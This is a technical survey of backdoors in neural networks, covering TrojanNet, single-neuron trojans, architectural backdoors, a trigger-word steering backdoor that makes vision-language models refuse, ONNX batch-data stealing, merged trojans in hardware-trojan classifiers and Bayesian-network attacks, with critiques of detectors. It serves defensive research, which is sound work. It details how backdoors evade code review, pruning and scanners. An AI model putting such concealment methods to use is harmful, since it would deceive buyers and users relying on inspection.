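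On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored the poisoned networks above its threshold of 2 and the TrojanNet one close to a clean network. NeuronInspect, a detector that examines which pixels influence each prediction, did the same. The Neural Cleanse result may have a second reason, which Tang and colleagues don't discuss. Their standard set-up puts a trojan on every label, so no label would stand out. This can't fully explain the result, though, because the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered for infected labels were as large as those for clean ones.

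Pruning might do better in principle, because the trojan's output neurons are inactive on clean images. But the defender would have to prune the added layers, and a defender who knows those layers are there can simply delete them. Tang and colleagues also sketch a detector that searches for the smallest input that strongly activates each neuron. Applied to a TrojanNet neuron, it indicated the trigger's position, but they present this result as preliminary.

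### One added neuron: PoTrojan and LoneNeuron

Other attacks add much less. *PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) inserts either one or three neurons into a hidden layer and leaves all existing weights alone. The single neuron adds up the activations of the previous layer and outputs 1 only if the total exactly equals the total for one picture that the attacker chose in advance. The three-neuron version gets a similar effect from simpler parts. One neuron fires if the total is high enough, another fires if it isn't too high, and the third fires only if the first two do. The added connections to the next layer then push the network towards the attacker's class.

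Zou and colleagues tried this at every layer of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. Each of five chosen pictures always set off its own trojan, and none of 1,000 other pictures set off any. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that each trigger is one specific picture rather than a pattern the attacker can add to any picture. "One neuron" also slightly understates the addition in convolutional layers, where the added unit is an array of values.

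*LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that adds a single neuron just after the first convolutional layer. The neuron takes one binary digit from each of 32 numbers in that layer's output and fires if all 32 digits match a secret string. An ordinary image would match by chance about once in four billion times. To apply the trigger, the attacker searches for tiny changes to the pixels, at most five brightness levels each, that produce the right digits. Many different changes work for the same image, so the triggered images share no visible pattern. TrojanNet's black-and-white patch is much easier to see. In the paper's user study, people picked out 306 of 455 images that carried it.

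LoneNeuron succeeded 100% of the time on every image classifier tested, with no loss of clean accuracy, but only about 75% of the time on speech recognition. It adds seven lines of code. On the smallest network, it added 313 weights to the existing 560,000 or so and increased the file size by 0.11%.

A graph comparison would still find both attacks, although a person skimming the code is less likely to notice a smaller addition. PoTrojan leaves a layer with 4,097 neurons instead of the specified 4,096, and the extra neuron needs its own activation function because a ReLU can't test for an exact value. LoneNeuron has no second path from the image, but its graph contains a side branch after the first layer, with rounding and remainder operations that an image classifier doesn't ordinarily need.

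Many people don't look at a third-party model's source code at all. Liu and colleagues surveyed 400 people about how they check such models, and 54.8% of security researchers, 44.6% of machine learning researchers, 21.8% of practitioners and 19.4% of students said they inspect the source code by hand. More than a fifth of the researchers and practitioners said they use third-party models without any validation. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of inspection may be lower.

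### When the supplier also chooses the architecture

Comparing graphs requires a reference, but a buyer who downloads a model together with its code may have no specification except the one the supplier wrote.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* considers an extreme version of this case, in which the buyer keeps the supplier's architecture but trains new weights from scratch on new data. This is the reverse of *BadNets*, where the buyer controlled the architecture and the attacker controlled the weights. The architectural case is realistic because people often copy model definitions from open-source projects.

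The attack replaces a pooling layer, which normally shrinks the output of the convolutional layers to a fixed size. The altered layer also receives the original image and performs fixed calculations on it. One gives a large number where there are white pixels, and another where there are black pixels. Their product is large only if both occur within the same three-by-three square, as in a small checkerboard. The layer adds this product to its normal output, which barely changes unless the image contains a checkerboard. In that case, the added numbers are large enough to outweigh the image's real features.

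This detector contains no weights, so training can't change it directly. But if it often fired on ordinary images, the later layers would learn to subtract its effect. A first version had this problem because it looked for a plain white square, and white areas are common in photographs. The checkerboard rarely appears in training images.

In one test, the buyer retrained a backdoored network from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. Adding the checkerboard made the network label every face as Will Smith, which cut its accuracy roughly eightfold, to the level of guessing. Accuracy on clean photographs fell modestly. The same retraining removed a *BadNets*-style backdoor, which had existed only in the discarded weights.

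This durability leaves the attacker with less control. The attacker writes the architecture before the weights are known, and the altered layer treats all classes alike, so the attacker can cause errors but can't choose which ones. The Will Smith result, for example, was an accident of training. Surviving retraining also seems to require a path from the image to the output with no trainable weights that could cancel the signal. When the paper's researchers ran an automated search for backdoored architectures, training erased every usable backdoor it found within a few epochs (passes through the data). They suspect that their search covered too narrow a range of designs, so this is only weak evidence that such a path is necessary.

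If TrojanNet can't avoid a direct link from input to output, inspectors have something definite to look for, and the paper's advice to reject designs with such a link makes sense. The rule is harder to apply to computer-designed architectures, which are already irregular.

### Steering a vision-language model

The 2026 paper *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* gives the attacker back a choice of outcome by assuming that the buyer keeps the weights. Its targets are models that process images together with text. Inside such a model, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the input so far. The attack adds a fixed vector $s$ to that list at one layer $i$ when a trigger word appears in the prompt:

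$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x) = \phi_i(x) + s\,T(x)$$

$T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. To find $s$, the attacker runs two small sets of prompts through the model, such as prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and multiplies the difference between their average representations by a strength factor. Thirty-two pairs were enough to make a model refuse harmless questions. With the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused 100% of the time on both test sets, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% of the time on one and 99.8% on the other. Performance without the trigger didn't change.

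Routine checks would miss this for two reasons. The code stores $s$ as a constant rather than a trainable parameter, so tools that list a model's parameters don't show it, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't alter it. $T$ is a short sequence of standard arithmetic operations on the numbers that represent words, with no "if" statement for a reviewer to notice. That probably contributed to the poor results in the code-review study described earlier.

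Still, the buyer here effectively has a specification, because Qwen3-VL and LLaVA are public models whose original publishers distribute the code. Comparing the download with the publisher's version would show the new lines, including an unexpected route by which the prompt's word numbers reach a layer halfway through the network. The buyer lacks a reference version only if the architecture is new or the original publisher is the attacker.

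### Backdoors in a stored computation graph

Reading the source code doesn't help if the model comes as a stored graph. ONNX, a common exchange format, saves a network's operations and weights in a file that other software can run directly. Someone who edits that file can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses such edits to attack other users of the model. Servers usually process several users' requests together, in a batch, to make better use of the hardware. When the attacker's prompt starts with a secret command, the added operations copy data between positions in the batch, so the attacker can receive another user's output or replace it. A steering variant can also make the model repeat the other user's prompt, which worked in 88%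 to 100% of trials at the best layer of each of three language models.

Their defence tries to prove that one user's data can never affect another user's output, rather than looking for suspicious parts. The checker numbers the users in the batch and follows these numbers through every operation in the graph, recording only the lowest and highest that could have influenced each value. If a value depends on user 2 alone, the record is (2, 2). Adding a weight leaves the record unchanged, because weights belong to no user. Adding a value from user 5 changes it to (2, 5), and no later operation can undo that. If the record for every output contains only its own user's number, no user's data can affect another's output, however well an attacker has disguised the operations.

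Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. It proved 361 of them free of leaks and found leaks in 269. None of these leaks looks deliberate, since they all came from a standard operation that compresses numbers to save memory and sets its scale from the whole batch. The other 1,050 files had neither result. The checker needs fixed data sizes throughout the graph and a rule for every type of operation, and it can't yet handle models that build their graph while running. Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates at another size would go undetected unless the operator checks every version in use.

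For most buyers, a larger limitation is the property this test checks. TrojanNet would pass, because its trigger changes only the output returned to the person who sent it, as a normal input does. Proving that no hidden trigger exists would require a precise statement of what the network should output for every input, and buyers who had that wouldn't need a neural network.

For backdoors of that ordinary kind, the 2025 and 2026 proposals are less conclusive. The vision-language paper recommends auditing a model's accompanying code and internal representations for behaviour that only a trigger would switch on. Küchler and colleagues mention earlier work that used language models to look for the backdoor, but object that this offers no guarantee. All these methods are also hard to evaluate because, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, no mainstream benchmark includes networks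 with their malicious parts marked. Researchers therefore can't measure how often a detector finds those parts or whether a repair removes them completely.

Checking the file may not be enough either. Before a graph runs, a compiler translates it into instructions for particular hardware. Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler does this faithfully, but they cite a 2024 attack, ImpNet, in which a tampered compiler adds the backdoor during translation. The buyer can't find this backdoor by inspecting the graph, because it exists only in the compiled program.

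## The University of Florida attack: a trojan network merged with a benign one

A buyer could detect TrojanNet by comparing the network with the specification, because its trigger detector sits outside the layers the buyer ordered. Pan and Mishra describe an attack that would remove this weakness. The attacker trains a detector separately, as in TrojanNet, and then merges its neurons with those of the benign network. Pan and Mishra published the attack in a 2022 conference paper and a longer journal version, which their group's publication list at the University of Florida dates to 2023.

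Pan and Mishra attack a classifier that inspects chip designs. A company that designs chips may buy some of its circuits from other firms, and a dishonest firm can hide a hardware trojan in one of them. A hardware trojan is a few extra logic gates that do harm under rare conditions. In Pan and Mishra's example, three gates detect an unusual combination of signals, and a fourth then inverts one of the circuit's outputs. Ordinary testing is unlikely to produce that combination, so researchers have trained classifiers to recognise hardware trojans from a circuit's structure. A company might buy such a classifier instead of training its own.

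The attacker profits when the classifier passes an infected circuit. This requires a dishonest classifier supplier to cooperate with a circuit seller who knows the backdoor's trigger, unless one supplier sells both products. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) describes a related attack that uses data poisoning, in which the circuit seller is the trainer's accomplice.

These classifiers take a list of whole numbers describing the surroundings of one wire or region, rather than the circuit diagram itself. One such number is the count of gate inputs four steps upstream. A high count is suspicious because gates that detect a rare combination of signals need many inputs. *R-HTDetector* (Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues, 2022) lists 51 features of this kind.

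Pan and Mishra divide 11 features between the two networks. The benign network gets the eight that describe what lies upstream, and the trojan subnetwork gets the three that describe what lies downstream: the number of flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) within five steps, the number of loops of up to five steps, and the distance to the circuit's output.

### A trigger made of redundant gates

The trigger is a change to the circuit that alters those three numbers but not what the circuit does. A simple simulation would reveal a change in function, so the attack uses logically equivalent substitutions, such as replacing one gate with several that compute the same result. R-HTDetector uses 16 such patterns, one of which puts two inverters in a wire. The inverters cancel out, so the signal stays the same, but points upstream can now be two steps further from the output. Pan and Mishra keep the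 changes below 25 gates, because a large addition would show in the chip's area or power use.

They call the two sets of features orthogonal, meaning that the attacker can adjust the trojan's three inputs without disturbing the benign network's eight. This is true at a single point in the circuit, but less clear for the circuit as a whole, because gates downstream of one point are upstream of others, where they may change the numbers the benign network receives. Neither version of the paper discusses this possibility.

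Another drawback of giving the trojan only three integers is that it cannot distinguish a circuit containing the trigger from a benign circuit with the same three values. The backdoor is reliable only if the attacker's changes produce values that rarely occur otherwise.

### Two networks and a switch

Pan and Mishra's benign network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. They train it normally on 50 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public benchmark collection, and on copies with hardware trojans inserted. It classifies 98.5% of unmodified circuits correctly.

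The trojan subnetwork trains on the same circuits with different labels. An original circuit is labelled 0 and a copy with substituted gates is labelled 1, whether or not the circuit contains a hardware trojan. Pan and Mishra considered a hand-written check for particular feature values but rejected it as inflexible and easy to spot. They tested three learned designs instead: one with three fully connected layers, one with five layers like the benign network's, and one with 22 layers modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

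Pan and Mishra give three reasons for training the networks separately. They expect data poisoning to be difficult and to cause overfitting, because one network would have to give opposite answers for circuits that differ only slightly. The attacker can also reuse the benign network with a new trigger, and can train both networks at the same time. *PoisonedGNN* provides some support for the first reason. With suitable settings, its attack reached a 100% success rate on all three hardware-trojan datasets. But when the trigger was 20% of the circuit's size, clean accuracy averaged about 57%, compared with 80% to 87.5% for the unpoisoned networks. This evidence is weak because each test set had only five or eight circuits and the networks were of a different type from Pan and Mishra's.

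A step function $H$ connects the two networks. It is 1 if the trojan subnetwork $\bar M$ recognises the trigger in circuit $x$ and 0 otherwise. Both versions of the paper print the trojan's contribution to the output as

$$-\lambda \, H(\bar M(x)) \, L(M(x), y)$$

where $M$ is the benign network, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $L$ is the training loss, which compares the prediction with the correct label $y$. This can't be what the finished network computes. Nobody supplies the correct label when the classifier is in use, since finding it is the classifier's job. The formula would also work badly if the label were available. The loss is about 0.01 when the benign network gives the right answer with 99% confidence, so the trojan would contribute almost nothing in the cases where it has to overturn a confident, correct answer.

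The text beside the formula describes the contribution as "a scaled inverse of normal model output", which makes more sense. On that reading, $M(x)$ takes the place of the loss, and adding the two networks' outputs gives

$$M(x) - \lambda \, H(\bar M(x)) \, M(x) = \left(1 - \lambda \, H(\bar M(x))\right) M(x)$$

Without the trigger, $H$ is 0 and the benign network's scores are unchanged. With the trigger and $\lambda = 2$, both scores change sign, so scores of 3 for "infected" and −1 for "clean" become −3 and 1. Any $\lambda$ above 1 reverses the order of the two scores, so a clean circuit that carries the trigger would also be misclassified, as infected.

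The attack's success rate reached 100% once the circuits contained about 5 substitutions for the smallest trojan subnetwork and 20 for the largest. With the smallest, the rate still fluctuated by about 10% after that. Pan and Mishra attribute this to overfitting, which lets some normal circuits set off the trojan. Such false matches are to be expected from a detector with three integer inputs.

The same substitutions can fool a classifier that has no backdoor. In R-HTDetector's tests, an ordinary classifier caught 75.2% of a hardware trojan's wires on average, but only 42.2% after five well-chosen substitutions. Pan and Mishra compare their attack with an earlier version of this method, which succeeded much less often than theirs with fewer than 25 substitutions and needed 44 in their comparison of overhead. The backdoor therefore makes the attack more reliable and the change to the circuit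 smaller, but it requires the attacker to supply the classifier.

### A merger small enough to write out

So far, the two networks are still separate components with a switch between them, and a buyer who compared graphs would find them. A toy example helps to show what merging can and can't hide. It has six inputs, each 0 or 1. The benign network uses $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the trojan uses the trigger features $x_5$ and $x_6$. The trojan is a single ReLU neuron that computes

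$$\max(0,\; x_5 + x_6 - 1.5)$$

This is 0.5 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing weights are −8 to the "infected" score and +8 to the "clean" score, so it subtracts 4 from the first and adds 4 to the second when both features are on, and changes neither otherwise. The toy adds fixed amounts because the scaled inverse requires multiplying one activation by another, and an ordinary layer can add activations but can't multiply them together.

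Suppose the buyer ordered one hidden layer of three neurons. The attacker trains a benign network with only two and uses the third for the trojan. The weights into the hidden layer are then, with one row per neuron and one column per input,

$$W_1 = \left[\begin{array}{rrrr|rr} 1 & 2 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \hline 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{array}\right]$$

with biases 0, 0 and −1.5. The weights from the hidden layer to the two scores are

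$$W_2 = \left[\begin{array}{rr|r} 1 & -1 & -8 \\ 0 & 2 & 8 \end{array}\right]$$

with biases 0 and −1. Take an infected circuit with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = x_4 = 0$. The first neuron outputs 3 and the second 0, so the scores are (3, −1) and the network classifies the circuit as infected. If $x_5$ and $x_6$ are both on, the trojan changes the scores to (−1, 3), and the infected circuit passes as clean. If only one of them is on, nothing changes.

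This network has the architecture that the buyer ordered. Its graph has no extra layer or second path, so the comparison that exposes TrojanNet does not detect the trojan. But the trojan is still visible in the weights. The zeros in $W_1$ divide it into two blocks, one for each network, which share no inputs or neurons. A deeper network built the same way would have two blocks in every hidden layer, joined only at the output.

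### Why shuffling the neurons hides nothing

The attacker can disguise the blocks a little without affecting the output. If $\phi$ is the ReLU, then

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) = W_2 Q^{-1}\,\phi(Q W_1 x + Q b_1)$$

whenever the matrix $Q$ reorders the hidden neurons, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats two sets of weights as equivalent if these operations turn one into the other.

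Reordering could put the trojan neuron first or second instead of third. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orders and $d$ independent scale factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). An earlier circuit classifier that Pan and Mishra cite has a hidden layer of 500 neurons, which can be ordered in about $10^{1134}$ ways. An inspector can find a separate block of neurons without trying these orders. Starting from any neuron, the inspector lists the inputs with nonzero weights, adds every other neuron that uses one of those inputs, and repeats until the group stops growing. In the toy example, the trojan neuron uses only $x_5$ and $x_6$, and no other neuron uses either, so the block is complete.

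Rescaling doesn't hide the trojan neuron any better. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 8 and dividing its outgoing weights by 8 gives incoming weights of 8 and 8, a bias of −12, and outgoing weights of −1 and +1. This removes the conspicuous weights into the scores but leaves the zeros in place, and the inspector can cancel the scaling by dividing each neuron's incoming weights by the largest of them.

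Some networks allow further changes that preserve the output, though *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof that every architecture has networks that allow only reordering and rescaling. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several of these further changes. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the blocks in place. Adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights might appear to link the blocks until the inspector discards neurons that have no effect. Changing the input weights in directions that the data never use could fill in some of the zeros, but the trojan's features here include the distance to an output and the number of flip-flops, which vary in ordinary circuits.

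In a truly mixed network, each neuron would do some of the work of both original networks. Rearranging trained weights can't generally achieve this, because the ReLU comes between the layers. For two neurons with inputs of 1 and −1, applying the ReLU and then adding gives 1, but adding before applying the ReLU gives 0. The attacker has to find new weights, which normally requires more training.

One way would be to train a network of the ordered size to reproduce the joined pair's outputs on clean and triggered circuits. But this is close to data poisoning, which Pan and Mishra avoided because it is difficult for one network to learn opposite answers for nearly identical circuits. Training on clean circuits alone would remove that difficulty, but it would do nothing to preserve the backdoor, and any penalty on large weights would tend to weaken it.

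### One sentence on merging

Pan and Mishra don't say which route they took. Both versions of the paper describe the merger in one sentence: "After pruning and nodes merging, the result is the desired backdoored ML model." Neither gives an algorithm, a rule for choosing which neurons to combine, or the size of the merged network. The journal version adds that merging is straightforward because each connection has a fixed weight. Merging is straightforward for the block arrangement in the toy example, but not for real mixing of the two networks.

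The attacker's own pruning step is also unclear. Pruning whatever is inactive on clean circuits would remove the trojan, so the attacker would have to prune the networks before joining them or include triggered circuits when deciding what to remove.

Depth is a bigger gap in the account. The three-layer trojan could fit beside a five-layer benign network, since spare neurons can pass its result forward unchanged. The 22-layer trojan can't, because its layers must run in sequence. The attacker would have to lengthen the benign network to 22 layers, which the buyer would notice, or train a five-layer replacement for the trojan. A replacement might well work, since 22 layers are far more than three integers should need, but the delivered trojan would then not be the 22-layer design in the results.

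The buyer in these papers also might not check the network's architecture. Pan and Mishra justify merging by saying that buyers typically specify the architecture and would notice a separate detector. But the supplier chooses the architecture in both of their outsourcing cases, so merging would be necessary only if the buyer specified it, as in *BadNets*.

### Pruning with and without merging

The best evidence that the merger had an effect comes from the journal version, in which Pan and Mishra pruned networks with merged and unmerged trojans and measured how often the attack still worked. In a separate experiment, they retrained backdoored networks for 200 epochs on circuits the attacker had never seen, as a buyer would.

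| Trojan design | Attack success after pruning, not merged | After pruning, merged | After the buyer's retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 33.8% | 95.6% | 65.5% | 90.3% |
| 5 layers | 25.5% | 99.6% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| 22 layers | 11.6% | 99.8% | 82.1% | 99.5% |

Attack success after pruning averaged 98.3% with merging and 23.6% without. A merger like the one in the toy example wouldn't produce this difference, because its trojan neuron is inactive on every clean circuit, wherever it sits in the layer, and pruning would remove it. If the figures are right, at least some neurons in the merged networks must have served both trojan and benign functions. Pan and Mishra offer a similar explanation, that merging spreads the redundancy evenly and leaves no unimportant neurons to prune.

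The figures are limited evidence because the paper doesn't report how many neurons or connections the test removed, or what happened to clean accuracy. Light pruning would leave almost any backdoor in place, and a defender who prunes until accuracy starts to fall might get a different result. Still, the finding agrees with *Fine-Pruning*, where pruning alone also failed once the backdoor and the benign task shared neurons. Pan and Mishra cite that paper but tested pruning and retraining separately, not in the combination it recommends.

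Retraining alone lowered attack success from 100% to between 65.5% and 82.1%. Pan and Mishra say the backdoor survives because retraining changes the benign part of the network and leaves the trojan's weights unaffected. But the pruning figures suggest that the two parts were thoroughly mixed, and a fully merged network has no separate trojan weights to leave unaffected. It's also hard to see why the attack would fail on up to about a third of the circuits if a separate trojan had kept all its weights. The pruning and retraining experiments may have used differently built networks.

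In the last column, clean accuracy for the three-layer trojan is nine points lower than for the comparison attack, which doesn't alter the network and left clean accuracy at 99.2% after the same retraining. All three trojans were joined to the same kind of benign network, so the gap probably comes from clean circuits that set off the trojan by accident. A buyer who required at least 95% clean accuracy would have rejected the network with the three-layer trojan without knowing anything about backdoors.

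A second version of the retraining added circuits with random gate substitutions, the same kind of change that makes up the trigger. Attack success fell only a little further, to 60.5%, 68.0% and 76.1%, while clean accuracy with the three-layer trojan dropped to 75.1%. Pan and Mishra say that random substitutions can't cover every possible trigger.

Whether the backdoor survives also seems to depend on how long the buyer retrains the network. Alrahis and colleagues retrained three of their poisoned networks on clean circuits. After 50 epochs, the attack still worked every time on all three. After 200, it never worked on two but still worked every time on the third. The researchers point out that a company able to repeat the supplier's full training may not have needed the supplier. The Florida results cover only one length of retraining, so it isn't clear whether the backdoor had settled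 at around 75% or was still fading.

### Neural Cleanse and ABS on the merged networks

Pan and Mishra also ran the two scanners introduced earlier, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

| Trojan design | Neural Cleanse: detection accuracy | Tests needed | Time | ABS: detection accuracy | Tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 98.3% | 58.1 | 17.6 s | 84.4% | 6.5 | 48 s |
| 5 layers | 82.5% | 144.4 | 79.5 s | 78.0% | 19.8 | 20.5 s |
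| 22 layers | 87.1% | 2,106.5 | 16,445.8 s | 69.0% | 55.3 | 176.8 s |

Pan and Mishra use a modified version of Neural Cleanse. The original looks for an outlier among many labels, but a circuit classifier has only two. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so the anomaly index would be the same for every network. The modified version instead applies random gate substitutions to a circuit and checks whether the classifier's output changes sharply. This adaptation is sensible, but it assumes the defender already knows what kind of change the trigger involves.

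The paper reports no false-alarm rate. It doesn't specify how many clean networks the scanners examined, if any, or whether "detection accuracy" includes them. A buyer needs the false-alarm rate to judge how far to trust a flag. Suppose one purchased network in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 87% of those but also flags 10% of clean networks. Then only about one flagged network in 12 would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate near zero, nearly every flag would be correct. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

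Pan and Mishra conclude that their attack resists ABS, and regard Neural Cleanse as effective but too computationally intensive. That objection is weak, because the longest scan took a little over four and a half hours and a buyer would run it only once, before putting the classifier into service. By comparison, training the 22-layer trojan took about ten hours according to a table in the paper (500 epochs of 72.4 seconds each), though the text gives a much shorter time per epoch.

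They attribute ABS's lower scores to node merging, which would fit ABS's assumption that one neuron is enough to raise the target label. But they didn't report ABS results for unmerged trojans, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from merging and how much from using a scanner designed for images. Pruning the networks before scanning didn't help, and it lowered ABS's accuracy on the largest trojan to 62.3%.

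STRIP, which blends inputs, couldn't distinguish triggered circuits from clean ones. Pan and Mishra attribute this to their choice of separate features. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging three integers with those of another circuit may move them out of the range that activates the trojan, whereas a patch of pixels often remains recognisable after blending. In that case, the result would be due more to using STRIP on lists of integers than to merging.

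### A defender who knows about the attack

In the journal version, Pan and Mishra claim that the attack would succeed even against a defender who knows about it. They argue that pruning can't remove a merged trojan, that the classifier performs normally on ordinary infected circuits, and that a defender can't generate the exponentially many inputs needed to be sure of finding the trigger.

The Neural Cleanse results contradict the last point. A defender needs to hit the trigger only once, and random substitutions exposed the backdoor in most cases, after an average of 58 to about 2,100 tests. Pan and Mishra list the scan as unavailable to fully outsourced buyers, who can't see the weights, but the procedure they describe requires only submitting circuits and observing predictions. These figures also make the retraining results harder to understand. If so few random substitutions can set off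 the trojan, 200 epochs of training on randomly altered circuits should have included the trigger many times.

The number of possible circuits is enormous, but the trojan receives only three integers. If each had 100 possible values, a defender who could enter features directly would have a million combinations to try, which a classifier of this size could process quickly. The defender would take a circuit with a known hardware trojan, keep its other eight features fixed and record which combinations make the classifier label it clean. A benign network might also change its answer for some circuits, because the downstream features carry information. But a combination that made the classifier label every infected circuit clean would be hard to explain without a backdoor. A defender who didn't know which three of the 11 features to vary would have 165 sets to check.

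The extra inputs are also visible. Node merging can hide neurons inside a layer, but the first layer still takes 11 numbers when the buyer ordered a network that takes eight. All three of the trojan's features are on R-HTDetector's list of 51, so a supplier could present them as a normal part of the design. The trojan is easiest to hide from a buyer who asks for more features than the benign network needs, and a buyer who had specified the full list would see nothing odd.

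The defender can also modify the circuits rather than the classifier. R-HTDetector trains a classifier on correctly labelled circuits with deliberately chosen substitutions. After an attacker had modified the circuits, this classifier caught between 78% and 86% of the hardware trojans' wires on average, compared with 42% to 50% for an ordinary classifier. False alarms rose slightly, as the share of normal wires classified correctly fell from 96.8% to 94.6%. These tests didn't involve a backdoor, and the defence requires the buyer to train the classifier.

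A check that takes less work is to simplify suspicious circuits before screening them, as Alrahis and colleagues suggest. The trigger's gates have no effect on the circuit's function, and chip-design software routinely removes redundant logic. When Alrahis and colleagues ran their own trigger, a chain of inversions that cancel out, through a standard design tool, the result was identical, gate for gate, to the circuit without the trigger. They also expect that an attacker could design triggers to survive this. Pan and Mishra's substitutions are logically redundant too, and pairs of inverters are an obvious target for such a tool, but nobody has reported testing simplification against Pan and Mishra's attack. The classifier might also need training on simplified circuits, since simplification changes the features of benign designs.

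## The Bayesian case: merging weights that are probability distributions

Pan and Mishra rated two defences against their circuit attack as highly effective: Neural Cleanse and Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. In May 2022 they also released an attack on Bayesian networks, *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*. It describes node merging, which the circuit papers cover in a single sentence, in enough detail for a reader to check the mathematics.

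### Weights that change with every run

Training a Bayesian network starts from a prior $p(w)$, which describes the weights that seem plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well the weights $w$ explain it. Calculating $p(D)$ exactly would mean integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which is impractical for all but very small networks. The usual shortcut is to give each weight a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and adjust its mean and variance during training, so the network stores two numbers per weight.

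To make a prediction, the software draws a value for every weight and runs the result as an ordinary network. It does this $T$ times and averages the answers:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

Pan and Mishra give two main reasons why this should stop a backdoor. First, the random weights disturb both the trigger detector and its effect on the output. Second, a supplier can't merge a trojan into the network, because distributions can't be added as simply as fixed weights. The attack paper calls model injection "infeasible" for this second reason, while the journal paper on circuits says only that it "may not be effective".

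The circuit attack had always worked on ordinary networks, but with the same number of gate substitutions it succeeded in less than half of the 30 trials on each Bayesian version. Pan and Mishra don't report the clean accuracy of these versions, so it's unclear how much accuracy is lost by using this defence. The journal paper dates from 2023, after the attack that was supposed to break the defence.

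A supplier could fake a Bayesian network by adding random noise to the output of an ordinary one. A buyer who can read the weights would notice, because the weights would have no variances. But a supplier could include variances that are all close to zero. That network would be Bayesian in form but would behave like an ordinary one, and any backdoor in it would still work, so a buyer has to check that the variances are large enough to affect the network's behavior.

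### Bayesian training on poisoned data

The claim that Bayesian networks are inherently immune to backdoors is doubtful even without a clever attack. In Bayes' theorem, $D$ is whatever data the supplier used for training. If some examples carry a trigger and a wrong label, weights that respond to the trigger fit $D$ better than weights that ignore it, so training makes them more probable. Drawing the weights at random gives little protection if nearly every draw contains a working trigger detector.

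Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already tested this with triggers like those in *BadNets*. They trained Bayesian networks to label any image containing the trigger as the next class. On handwritten digits, the networks gave the attacker's label for at least 99.4% of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks did so for 88% to 90%, about as often as they classified clean photographs correctly.

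The set-up favoured the attack, because triggered examples made up between 10% and 50% of the training samples and the prior came from an ordinary network trained on the same poisoned data. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Bayesian networks are inherently immune to backdoors, or with Pan and Mishra's belief that their backdoor attack was the first to work on such networks.

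Subedar and colleagues also checked whether the network was less certain about triggered images, measuring uncertainty by how much the separate runs disagreed. With 10% poisoning, a triggered digit got a higher uncertainty score than a clean one 83% of the time, compared with 59% for photographs. With 50% poisoning, both figures were close to 50%, the level expected by chance. They conclude that the network would need training on clean data to recognise the trigger as unusual, and a dishonest supplier has no reason to train it that way.

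Some of the confidence in Bayesian networks comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found them significantly more robust, but the attacks were designed for an ordinary network. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that, in the limit of very large networks, Bayesian networks are robust to attacks that follow the network's slope. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) don't dispute this theory, but they found coding errors in experiments that members of Bortolussi and Carbone's group had published earlier. In one case, correcting the errors reduced accuracy on attacked digits from a reported 97% to about 2%. They also refuted a robustness claim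 in a 2021 paper that Pan and Mishra cite in support of Bayesian networks' stability.

None of these studies tested backdoors, and even a correct theorem about slopes wouldn't rule them out. TrojanNet's triggers worked every time even though its detector had almost no slope on clean images.

### A distribution meant to cancel another

The benign network in the 2022 attack has eight layers and is modelled on AlexNet. The attacker aims to cancel this network's output when the trigger appears and replace it with the attacker's chosen class.

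The attacker first describes the benign output as a mixture of $K$ Gaussians:

$$q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Each Gaussian has a mean $\mu_k$, a variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the total, and the shares add up to 1. An algorithm called expectation maximisation finds these parameters iteratively. In each round, it estimates how likely each Gaussian is to have produced each observed value, then uses these estimates to recalculate the means, variances and shares. The fit took 3 Gaussians and 8 rounds on the simplest dataset, and 12 Gaussians and 55 rounds on the hardest.

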